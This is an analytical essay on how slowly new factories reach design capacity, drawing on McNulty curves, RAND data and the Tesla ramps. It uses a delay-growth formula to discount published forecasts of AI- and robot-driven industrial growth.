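Terry McNulty, an American metallurgical engineer, reached similar conclusions by a simpler method. In 1998 he surveyed 41 metallurgical and chemical plants and plotted each one's output, as a percentage of design capacity, against the time since start-up. He drew four typical curves from the data (MacKinnon, Mackey and McNulty, *Mcnulty Curves*). Mining companies and their lenders now use the curves to check whether a new plant's forecast is plausible.

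The engineering company Hatch lists what puts a plant on each curve, in *The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2025).

| Curve | Features of its plants |
|---|---|
| Series 1, the fastest | Mature technology, detailed pilot tests, trained workers, experienced supervisors, technical help during start-up |
| Series 2 | At least one weakness, such as prototype equipment, incomplete pilot tests, extreme heat or corrosion, or careless engineering of simple jobs like moving materials |
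| Series 3 | Series 2 weaknesses plus some others, such as a poorly understood raw material, serious design flaws, or rushed engineering and construction |
| Series 4, the slowest | More weaknesses still, such as undersized equipment, prototypes in two or more critical steps, or chemistry that nobody understood |

Tesla's first Model 3 ramp had prototype machinery, badly engineered parts delivery and a rushed schedule, so it would be on the Series 3 curve at best. Tesla's Shanghai plant would be on the Series 1 curve.

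McNulty has kept adding plants, and about half of the roughly 140 he had examined by 2025 followed the fastest curve. Hatch's *Part 5 The ramp up series Beyond the curves* (2026) counts more than 150 projects and reports that a quarter of ramps still fail, without defining failure. Both figures are far better than the famous cases would lead one to expect, and they roughly match RAND's, where half the plants came close to their design output within a year and a quarter did very badly.

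A plant that uses new technology can still ramp up quickly. Hatch points to novel processes that started well after rigorous pilot tests, and to proven ones that failed because the owner had not prepared for the start-up. Campbell, Vardill and Trytten, three engineers at the Canadian company Dynatec, described both kinds of result in a 1999 article that is reproduced in Alcan's *Vérification du procédé LCLL (Dynatec)* (2004).

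One of their successes is the Lihir gold plant in Papua New Guinea. Dynatec's predecessor tested the process at 7 to 15 kilograms an hour and shipped in seawater, because the sea might leak into the mine. The full plant was more than 26,000 times larger, yet it reached its design rate for treating the ore in under six months. A nickel refinery in the Philippines never sustained more than 80% of its design rate, although each of its roasters was only 34 times the size of the pilot version. The roasters worked, but the machinery around them caused problems because nobody had tested it in a similar arrangement, much as Tesla's lifters failed around an otherwise fairly simple assembly process.

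The same article contains a clear example of the gap between a burst and a sustained rate. The Key Lake uranium mill in Canada reached its design rate within nine months of starting, but it took three years to produce a full year's output at that rate. (Dynatec's engineers were describing processes that their own company had developed, so they had some reason to emphasise the successes.)

McNulty's lists are less rigorous than RAND's formula. He sorted plants by how they had performed and then looked for what each group had in common, so he was bound to search harder for mistakes at plants that had started slowly. One item that Hatch emphasises, the project team's practical wisdom, is especially hard to judge before the result is known. Hatch also sells help with start-ups. Still, *The Impact of Commissioning and Start-Up Performance on a Mining/Metallurgical Project* (Mackey and Nesset,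 2003) also reports that start-up time rises with the degree of innovation, so the main pattern does not depend on McNulty's sorting alone.

McNulty (2004), in *Minimization of Delays in Plant Startups*, claims that the paper's conclusions extend to most types of projects. That is plausible for the general lesson about untested steps, but much less certain for the curves, which come from plants where material flows through pipes, furnaces and tanks, not from lines that assemble thousands of separate parts.

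### Choosing a reference class

Reference-class forecasting starts from the results of similar past projects instead of the plan for the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later developed it into a method for large construction projects. The forecaster picks a group of comparable projects, looks at how far each one missed its forecast, and applies that spread to the new project, adjusting further only with good reason.

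Suppose a company expects its new factory to reach its target production rate in 12 months. Ten comparable factories had stretch factors of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 and 4.5. Half of them took no more than 1.5 times as long as planned, so the company has an even chance of reaching the rate within 18 months. Eight of the ten took no more than 2.4 times as long, so for an 80% chance of meeting its announced date, the company should allow 29 months.

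Some evidence from steel plants suggests that forecasts based on past start-ups can be more accurate than managers' own. *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* covers plants that cast molten steel in a continuous strand, a new technology at the time. Half of them took 30 months or more to go from the first good unit to regular production at full capacity. A statistical method predicted this duration to within six months for two-thirds of the plants, and in many cases it would have been much more accurate than the managers' expectations.

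Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Nickel plants that leach ore with hot acid under high pressure had a terrible reputation because many of the early ones never reached their stated capacity. A forecaster in the late 2010s who used them as the reference class would have expected another failure on Obi Island in Indonesia. But Obi's designers closely followed a plant they had already built in Papua New Guinea, and Obi reached its stated capacity in 12 months, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Rise of Indonesian HPAL*. Another Indonesian plant of the same type, designed for 60,000 tonnes a year, was running at 80,000 by 2026, one of its shareholders told S&P Global. Copies of working plants would have been a better reference class than all high-pressure nickel plants.

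Some projects have no obvious reference class. Verbaan notes in *Industry Track Record in Ramping-up Critical Mineral Projects* that a new copper or gold plant can be compared with many predecessors, but that comparison is harder for plants producing rare earths, battery materials and other newly important minerals. Their owners may need extra pilot or demonstration plants to get the information a benchmark would have provided.

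Factories designed by AI present the same difficulty, because they have no long record. It is most reasonable to class them by what they contain. RAND's formula has no term for who designed the plant. If an AI system designs a factory with several steps that nobody has run commercially, the factory belongs with the pioneer plants, which averaged 66% of design capacity. RAND found that the plants below 40% had four or more new steps and few balances based on earlier plants. If the system copies a factory that already runs well, the starting estimate is 94%, the average for plants without new steps.

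There are decent reasons to expect AI to do better than its reference class. It could calculate flows more accurately where the physics is well understood, and it could keep the detailed records that RAND's companies neglected. Hatch worries that experienced engineers are retiring and taking their judgement with them, but this would matter less if software retained that judgement. However, cheap design work may tempt owners to put more new steps into one plant. RAND saw this happen without AI, when companies that wanted the best possible plant combined several innovations they could have introduced one at a time.

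The better forecast applies only to some copies. Merrow and colleagues expected follow-on plants to improve only if they came after the first plant's start-up and early operation, if its lessons reached their designers, and if nobody added unnecessary improvements. If an owner starts building ten copies before the first factory has run for a few months, all ten should be forecast as pioneer plants.

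## Forecasts of AI-run factory growth

Several researchers think that physical output could double about every year once AI and robots can do all the work people now do to build and run factories. At that pace, half of all capacity would be less than a year old, so the time a new plant takes to reach its planned rate would matter far more than it does today. Three analyses give enough detail to check against past ramps. Two estimate how fast an automated economy could grow, and one estimates how many robots the world could be making by the end of 2030.

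### Better-directed workers, then robot factories

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, described growth in three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but they follow instructions from AI. The best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as average ones, and AI instructions could bring most people close to the best. Davidson and Hadshar add gains from better-run firms and from office workers who move to manual jobs after being replaced by AI. They estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold in all.

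This stage needs no new robots, and it could remove some causes of late ramps. Willow Run's untrained workers, for example, would have gained a lot from expert instructions at every station. But machines limit output too. US construction sites work about 40 hours a week and mines 46, according to figures in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (Binder, 2026), a technical paper by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. If they ran all 168 hours, output would be 4.2 times its current level in construction and 3.7 times in mining, and faster work could plausibly supply the rest of a tenfold gain. Utilities already run about 140 hours a week, so a tenfold gain there would need new power stations, which would also have to be built and ramped up.

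In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took about six years to double. In an appendix, Davidson and Hadshar use a couple of rough approaches to estimate how long the first doublings would take if robots did the building. They assume today's physical technology and as much AI labour for design and management as anyone wants. Their tentative estimate is on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade.

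Using robots to make more robots would take much longer than the price of a robot might suggest. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock. But making more robots also requires foundries, motor factories, chip plants and power stations, which together cost far more than the robots and take longer to reproduce.

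Davidson and Hadshar then expect growth to speed up, because robots get cheaper to make as their makers gain experience. Judging by learning curves in related industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the number of robots doubles every year at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, would take about 5.4 years, compared with ten years at a constant growth rate.

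That schedule requires delays to shrink as fast as costs. If robots become half as expensive but a factory still takes a year to build and bring up to full production, the growth rate can't double. Davidson and Hadshar mention regulation and human adaptability as possible brakes but don't quantify either. They guess that raw materials won't be a lasting limit. In their last stage, very small machines take over and could double in number in weeks or days. They base this on animals such as rats, which can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies, which can do so in days.

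### A two-industry example

Binder reaches a similar doubling time from more detailed data. The US government's input-output tables for 2017 record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry holds. From these, Binder calculates the maximum rate at which the whole system could copy itself if it reinvested everything it made, using a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann.

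An invented economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes $50 million of steel a year, using $50 million of machines. The other makes $100 million of machines a year, using all the steel and another $75 million of machines. Together they have $125 million of machines, a tenth of which wear out each year.

Of the $100 million of new machines, $12.5 million replace worn-out ones, and the other $87.5 million add 70% to the stock. If both industries receive their share, both grow by 70% a year and stay in the same proportion. At that rate, compounded continuously, output doubles in about 12 months. The table adds three variations.

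| Case | Machines and robots in place | Wear out each year | Added each year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, labour free | $125m | $12.5m | $87.5m | 70% | 12 months |
| Other buyers take $70m of the machines | $125m | $12.5m | $17.5m | 14% | 5 years |
| Robots replace workers, at a tenth of the machines' value | $137.5m | $13.8m | $86.3m | 63% | 13 months |
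| The same robots at ten times the price | $250m | $25m | $75m | 30% | 28 months |

The second row is closer to a present-day economy, which consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. It has little reason to invest more, because there would be nobody to run the extra machines. Robots remove that limit, and they hardly slow growth as long as they cost little compared with the equipment they work on.

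The calculation treats delay as idle capital. If every new machine in the first row sat idle for six months before starting work, the doubling time would rise from 12 months to 16.

### Binder's results and their lags

The technical paper behind the article keeps 398 of the industries and adds two, one for robots and one for computing. It assumes that AI can do all human work but that no other technology improves.

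| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and equipment runs as much as it does now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computing have to be paid for | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Plants run at the rate they could manage in an emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Construction takes time and mining costs more | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

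According to the article, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. In the paper, however, the same rise lengthens the doubling time at current plant hours from 15 months to just over two years.

In the fourth row, the average delay before capital becomes productive is one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders spend money gradually, so a six-month average delay corresponds to a factory that takes about a year to build. Binder notes that most factories take one to two years, which would mean delays of six to twelve months. The six-month assumption is therefore at the fast end of current practice, though robot crews working day and night might well be faster.

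Binder's modeled factory produces its full output as soon as the equipment lag ends, whereas a real factory's output follows an S-curve and rises slowly at first. The lag is meant to cover installation and commissioning, but a month for that work is far less than the six to 24 months between first units and the planned rate in most recorded cases.

The 2017 tables already reflect some ramp problems, however, because they record what American industry produced with the equipment it had, including at plants that never reached their stated capacity. A permanent shortfall of the kind RAND found in its process plants therefore lowers Binder's growth rate. The tables capture little of the effect of slow starts, because few plants in 2017 were new. In an economy that grows by 3% a year and replaces another 3% of its plants, only about 6% of capacity is less than a year old. When output doubles every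 year, at least half of capacity is that new, and the 2017 average is a poor guide to how productive the typical plant would be.

The emergency rate in the third row is also somewhat doubtful, because it draws on a Census Bureau survey of what plants could produce and so is closer to a stated capacity than to a sustained rate. Using it shortens the doubling time by about four months, and the lags and mining costs in the next row add roughly that much back.

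*The AI industrial explosion part 3* treats delay more carefully. Binder gives each industry its own construction time and adds a longer commissioning period for difficult ones such as semiconductors. But the main scenario assumes the fastest construction times ever achieved and sets regulatory time to zero. It also leaves out waiting lists, on the grounds that a backlog for turbines or transformers reflects the length of the queue rather than manufacturing time. That is correct for an economy that has grown steadily and built its suppliers in advance. It is less convincing for the first few years, when every factory would need the same transformers at once and any factory left idle would lose output regardless of why the part was late.

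Part 3 also claims that growth could be faster still, with doubling times of four to eight months, if companies stopped designing production around expensive human labour. They could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. For several heavy industrial goods, the methods chosen in the calculation date from 1947.

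These changes may save capital, but they also increase the risk of a late ramp, because nobody has run a 1947 process with 2030 robots and the lighter machines would be new designs. RAND's study suggests that each untested step could reduce a plant's first-year output by about 10% of its design output. The faster forecasts therefore depend more on AI's ability to get new processes right than the basic forecast does.

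Binder answers some other objections reasonably well. If one task in 20 turned out to need a person, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could still grow twentyfold before running short of people. The objection about computer chips is harder to answer. A reader of part 1 argued that chip production might be the main bottleneck because of its complexity and long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that a larger chip industry could make up for the long lead times, but had not investigated this in detail.

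The calculation gives an upper bound on growth, limited only by the machines, because it assumes a planner who always invests in the right industry. Someone who reposted the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### The first doubling takes longer

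An economy can't grow at its maximum rate until it has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates how long correcting the mix would take, counting from the day AI can do all the work.

Binder first uses a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of GDP each year, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. The share invested has such a small effect because most of the automated sector's growth comes from reinvesting its own output.

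The detailed model follows 71 groups of industries and keeps consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they are small compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities grow the slowest of the important sectors because power generation is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of overall growth.

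With half of output invested and plants at the emergency rate, energy production first doubles after 2.6 years if new capital works immediately. With a half-year lag it takes 4.3 years, and with a one-year lag 5.8. With 30% of output invested, the range is 3.8 to 6.7 years. Each extra month of lag delays the first doubling by about three months. This is probably because the lags come one after another. A power station needs turbines, which need a turbine factory, which needs machine tools.

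The second doubling is faster, taking another 2.3 years if half of output is invested and the lag is half a year. So the forecast of yearly doubling applies only after several years of slower growth, and a late ramp in those years would cause the longest delay. Binder accepts that early lags may be longer than the model assumes, because builders would still be learning automated construction. But AI might already have shifted the economy towards automation by then, which would shorten the transition.

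In the model, more than 20 million robots are at work around year four, and hundreds of millions by year eight. Binder checks the year-four figure against a separate study of how fast companies could build robots.

### Wartime demand and robot factories

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were not a constraint. They start from factories and parts instead of the whole economy.

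Their first method is to compare how fast annual output was growing before and after earlier surges in demand. The last two columns here follow from their figures.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 | 6 months |
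| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière take an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable. Output of four-legged robots doubles about every ten months, so it grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that annual growth by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling time of five to seven months.

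These growth rates have an important advantage over Binder's calculation because they record tanks and aircraft that factories made, and so already include the effects of late factories, missing parts and untrained crews. But wartime governments could order a whole car industry to change its product, and people already knew how to make the new products. It is also hard to say whether a commercial rush for robots would be weaker or stronger than a wartime one, and Denain and Rivière leave that question open.

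Their second method is to identify what would limit production, starting with the time it takes to build a new factory. They estimate that a company in a hurry could build one in China in six to nine months, though ten to 12 is usual. It takes two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant is quicker in those countries, and Ford changed one in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

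The lower Chinese figure rests partly on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which Denain and Rivière say went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Binder cites 168 days for construction alone. Tesla reported complete trial cars after about ten months and took longer to reach its planned rate. These figures are all correct, but a forecaster who uses the 168 days leaves out most of the ramp.

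Floor space seems manageable. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet, the size of about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories. It would also take around 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants.

Denain and Rivière base their estimate of floor space on a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by Agility, an American robot maker. The plant is supposed to make 10,000 humanoids a year but makes 150 to 500. They assume that it could reach 60% of its target. At its present output, making 10 million robots a year would require between 1.4 and 4.7 billion square feet. Their assumption is still reasonable for a mature plant, because car factories make about that many vehicles per square foot, but no humanoid factory had reached that level when they wrote.

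The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, the type used in joints such as the thigh, each year. A fairly simple humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for at most about 500,000 robots a year, if they all go to humanoids. The supply of a second type, common in elbows, limits production to the same number.

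Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, because manufacturers can expand without clean rooms or the extreme precision of chipmaking. But robots with complex hands, such as Tesla's Optimus, which has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, could need at least three times as many reducers as simple humanoids. A supply that was enough for 2 million simple humanoids would then be enough for fewer than 700,000 of these robots.

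In Denain and Rivière's main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year, and companies spend much of 2028 building factories. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Growing from 200,000 to between 1.5 and 3 million in three years means doubling every nine to 12 months. They assume production is already doubling every nine months just before the surge, so their cautious figure includes no speedup from the extra demand.

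They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run everything, and they leave out robots that help build robots. Both choices make the forecast slower than it would be with capable AI. If production grew smoothly from 200,000 to 3 million robots a year and stayed there for a fourth year, companies would have made about 8 million robots in total, or about 28 million if production grew to 10 million a year. Binder's model includes both capable AI and robots that help build robots, and its 20 million robots in year four fit the more optimistic part of their range.

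### Humanoid output up to 2026

Denain and Rivière estimated that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They doubted this could continue, since output was tiny and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. If the trend had held exactly, companies would have made about 21,000 in the first half of 2026.

It seems to have held. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments in that half-year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from China alone. 廖 (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the head of a different Chinese industry body put the country's shipments above 40,000. The counts may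 differ partly because some probably include robots on wheels.

Two Chinese companies account for most of the growth. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had made 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree had made about 18,000 by August 12, not counting wheeled models, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Both ramps were fast, and they happened without AI managers or a surge in demand for robot labour.

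But the Chinese companies' robots are easier to make than the ones in the forecasts. Unitree's G1 is the size of a child and sells for about $13,500. A robot for a laboratory or a stage show doesn't have to work all day for years, and its buyer may not mind if it can't do a factory job. The Chinese ramps are good evidence that companies can assemble tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but weaker evidence that they can do the same with robots able to replace factory workers.

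### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla is trying to build a more ambitious robot and a much larger factory. It originally planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, according to Longport, an investors' news service. It later pushed its targets back.

| Date | Target | Output or state of the line |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Preparing a prototype close to the production design |
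| Second quarter of 2026 | | A few dozen a week |
| August 2026 | More than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | Several hundred a week |
| October 2026 | About 20,000 a week, in a year or longer | Most of the line installed, early production |
| December 2026 | Large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 | |

The October 2025 target comes from Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The weekly output figures come from a report by The Information that Lambert (2026) summarises in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Tesla has published no count. It left the space for Optimus capacity blank in its report for the third quarter of 2026, as 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. In the previous quarter's report, Tesla listed the California and Texas lines as under construction and warned that installed capacity is not the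 same as the current production rate.

Tesla will miss its old target of 50,000 robots in 2026 by a wide margin. Even if it made 1,000 robots every week from the start of August, it would have only about 22,000 by the end of the year. The actual number will probably be much lower.

Even so, a factory may install its stated capacity nearly on time. By October 2026 Tesla had installed most of a line designed for a million robots a year, close to the schedule it gave a year earlier. Musk said it would take at least another year to reach that rate because parts of the design were still changing, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). The latest date for large-scale production, around the fourth quarter of 2027 according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026), is about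 a year later than the 2025 plan. If Tesla reaches large-scale production at the end of 2027, the stretch factor will be about 1.8, close to the median for the cars, aircraft and satellites.

The causes are familiar. The hands break, parts don't line up on the assembly line, and suppliers struggle to keep up quality at volume. Tesla is also building in quantity before it has settled the design, a practice called concurrency, and it lacks an existing supply chain. On a 2026 earnings call transcribed by AllMind, Musk said Tesla had to create the whole supply chain or make the parts itself, and that the first part of the ramp would be "quite flat and long".

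Raising Optimus output from roughly 400 robots a week in August 2026 to 20,000 a week in October 2027 would require it to double about every two and a half months. Model 3 output grew slightly faster than that between late 2017 and the third quarter of 2018. The state of the product is a bigger difficulty than the rate of growth. Tesla uses most of the robots it makes for testing, training and collecting data. The version it plans to sell is a different one, which still has to meet stricter standards of durability and reliability. Tesla does not expect to deliver robots to other companies until around the end of 2027. An Optimus can therefore be counted as built well before it can do its job, as can an F-35 without working software.

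This is also where the forecasts' main assumption, that AI could do all human work, matters most. Such AI would presumably solve the software problem, one of the three Musk listed, and could help design hands and gears. It would still have to test physical robot hands until they wore out to learn how long they last.

### Delays that the forecasts count

The three forecasts leave out different things, so they can't be corrected by the same factor. Denain and Rivière's growth rates already include ordinary ramp friction, so adding a delay for it would count it twice. Binder includes construction time but very little of the climb from first unit to full rate. Davidson and Hadshar give only an order of magnitude, which a delay of several months would not contradict.

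| Friction | Davidson and Hadshar | Binder | Denain and Rivière |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the factory | Only within the rough estimate of a year | Counted, as an average wait of six months | Counted, at 6 to 9 months in China and 2 years or more in the West |
| Climb from first unit to full rate | No separate allowance | About a month of installation and commissioning, longer for chips in part 3 | Counted in the wartime growth rates, mostly omitted from factory times |
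| Plants that stay below stated capacity | No separate allowance | Counted at current plant hours, partly omitted at emergency rates | Partly counted, by reducing Agility's target to 60% |
| Shortages of parts | Guess that resources won't be a lasting limit | Counts each industry's capacity, omits waiting lists | Counted, especially for reducers |
| Design changes during production | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted for robots, included in wartime data |
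| Regulation | Mentioned without a figure | Mentioned in the article, set to zero in part 3's main scenario | No separate allowance |
| Shifting the economy towards heavy industry | No separate allowance | Counted, at about four years to the first doubling | Partly counted, through wartime conversions |
| **Gains that would offset friction** | | | |
| AI management | Counted | Assumed, with extra gains in part 3 | Omitted |
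| Robots that build robots | Counted | Counted | Omitted |

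## How much ramp friction should discount these forecasts

The effect of late factories on an automated economy depends on whether the delay happens once or repeats. If the first robot factories open a year late, everything after them is a year late too, but the economy then grows as fast as it would have without the delay. If every new factory takes an extra year to start working, growth is slower, because each factory has to wait before it can help build the next. A factory that never reaches its stated capacity also slows growth, even if it opens on time. A short formula gives rough numbers for these effects, as an illustration rather than a published forecast.

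### Growth when factories start late

Picture an economy of factories that build more factories. At its full stated rate, each unit of capacity builds *a* units of new capacity a year. In practice it sustains only a share *f* of that rate, and new capacity does nothing for *L* years before it starts work. The capacity that starts work today is therefore the output of the smaller stock of factories that existed L years ago. If K(t) is the capacity in use at time t, it grows at the rate

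K′(t) = f·a·K(t − L).

When capacity grows steadily at a rate r, the stock L years ago was e^(−rL) times today's. Dividing both sides by K(t) gives

r = f·a·e^(−rL).

The doubling time is 0.693/r, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a = 0.693 and no friction, the economy doubles every year. With a lag, r appears on both sides of the equation, so it is easiest to find by trial. For a lag of one year, r = 0.444 works, since 0.693 × e^(−0.444) is also 0.444. Doubling then takes 0.693/0.444, or 1.56 years.

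| Lag before new capacity works | All of stated capacity sustained | 85% sustained | 70% sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 years | 1.18 years | 1.43 years |
| 6 months | 1.30 | 1.49 | 1.74 |
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.75 | 2.01 |
| 2 years | 2.00 | 2.21 | 2.49 |

If output doubles every two years, the two-year lag halves the rate at which the economy adds capacity, because the stock of factories two years ago was half of today's.

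Lags matter more when growth is fast. A one-year lag lengthens a five-year doubling time by 13%, a one-year doubling time by 56% and a six-month doubling time by 100%. Lags are therefore a problem for the most optimistic estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a robot that earns a 200% annual return, and concludes that the number of robots could double in months if building factories is not a bottleneck. At that return (a = 2), doubling takes about four months with no lag, seven with a six-month lag and nearly ten with a one-year lag.

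For the same reason, doubling what each factory builds raises growth by only 56% if each one still takes a year to start producing. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* uses an equation of the same form for a one-industry economy, and finds that better machines add little once the lag is about as long as the doubling time. In biology, *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) treats a growing cell as a set of molecular machines that copy themselves, and uses delay equations because a cell can't assemble a complex part arbitrarily fast.

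The formula leaves out wear, so the table somewhat understates the delay from a low sustained rate. If a tenth of all capacity wears out each year, factories have to replace that tenth before they can expand. An economy that would double every year at full capacity then takes 1.5 years at 70% instead of 1.4, and 2.3 years at 50% instead of 2.0. At a low enough rate, it stops growing. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), which models factories on the Moon that build more factories, found that the project had to run at about half of the maximum manufacturing rate or more to survive and keep growing until it could make everything it needed. At half the maximum rate, its equipment levelled off near 100 tonnes for a while before growth accelerated.

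### One late start or a lag in every generation

The next table compares the kinds of friction over five and ten years, starting from an economy that would otherwise double every year.

| Friction | Growth over 5 years | Growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| A single one-year delay at the start | 16-fold | 512-fold |
| 70% of stated capacity sustained | 11-fold | 128-fold |
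| A one-year lag in every generation of factories | 9-fold | 85-fold |
| A one-year lag in every generation and 70% sustained | 6-fold | 31-fold |

The economy that starts a year late is always half the size of the one that started on time. If the lag repeats, the on-time economy is about 3.5 times as large after five years and 12 times as large after ten.

Binder argues that slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This holds for a one-time delay. Similarly, *The AI industrial explosion part 2* shows that a smaller initial investment lowers the whole growth path but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. But neither argument covers a lag that recurs with every new factory. Even a single delay can matter a great deal to a country competing with another. Binder notes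 in the same article that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

The figures for the repeated lag assume that some factories are already on order at the start. An economy with none on order would grow more slowly, because no new factory could open in the first year. With a one-year lag, its capacity would grow about 6.4-fold in five years instead of ninefold. If factories also sustained only 70% of their stated rate, it would grow 4.2-fold instead of about sixfold.

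### From slip to lag

The output lost during a ramp, divided by the planned rate, is a better measure of L than the ramp's slip. A late factory still produces something while it ramps up, and that output can go towards building other factories.

Tesla reached a quarterly average of 5,000 Model 3s a week 18 months late. If it had built 5,000 a week from the start of 2018, it would have made 325,000 by the end of March 2019. It made about 216,000. The missing 109,000 cars equal 22 weeks of output at the planned rate, so Tesla lost about five months of production to the 18-month delay.

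| Ramp | Time lost | Doubling time if every new factory lost as much |
|---|---|---|
| None lost | | 12 months |
| Tesla Model 3, against 5,000 a week from January 2018 | 5 months | 15 months |
| Average British jet engine of the early 1950s, against full output from the first month | 8 months | 17 months |
| Boeing 787, against 109 deliveries by the end of 2009 | 48 months | 33 months |

The range is wide, and the 787 is probably a poor guide to a factory that makes motors or machine tools. The table also assumes that every generation of factories has as much trouble as the first, although Tesla's Shanghai plant suggests that later ones have less. If the first factories lose a year but their copies lose only three months, the doubling time settles at about 14 months, and most of the friction acts like a single delay at the start. Repeated delays are a serious problem mainly if owners keep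 changing what they build, or if machine suppliers can't keep up.

The cases give a narrower range for f. Lockheed sustained 85% of its stated rate for the F-35 and Tesla just over 90% in Shanghai, while the process plants RAND studied averaged 72% in the second half of their first year. RAND's figure covers young plants, but it still applies to an economy that doubles every year, because most of the plants in that economy are young.

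### Lags that the forecasts already include

Applying the formula to a forecast that already allows for delay would count the same delay twice. Binder's growth rate for plants that run at the emergency rate is 0.79 a year with no lags. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* reports that it falls to 0.63 with average waits of six months for structures and about one month for equipment. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* puts structures at about half of all capital, so the average wait is about three and a half months. With that wait, the simple formula gives 0.65, very close to the 0.63 from the full model, which includes hundreds of industries.

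Anyone who thinks new capacity takes a year to start producing should therefore apply that lag to 0.79, the growth rate without lags, which gives a doubling time of 17 months. Applying it to 0.63, which already includes lags, counts some of the delay twice and gives 20 months. Similarly, f should reduce only Binder's emergency rates, because Denain and Rivière's wartime growth rates already reflect ordinary delays.

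Ramp friction could justify a larger discount to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. The appendix to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) notes that American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for every dollar of its physical capital, which suggests that capital could copy itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten that by a factor of two to four. They acknowledge that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but consider this a minor issue because very ambitious projects have been quicker.

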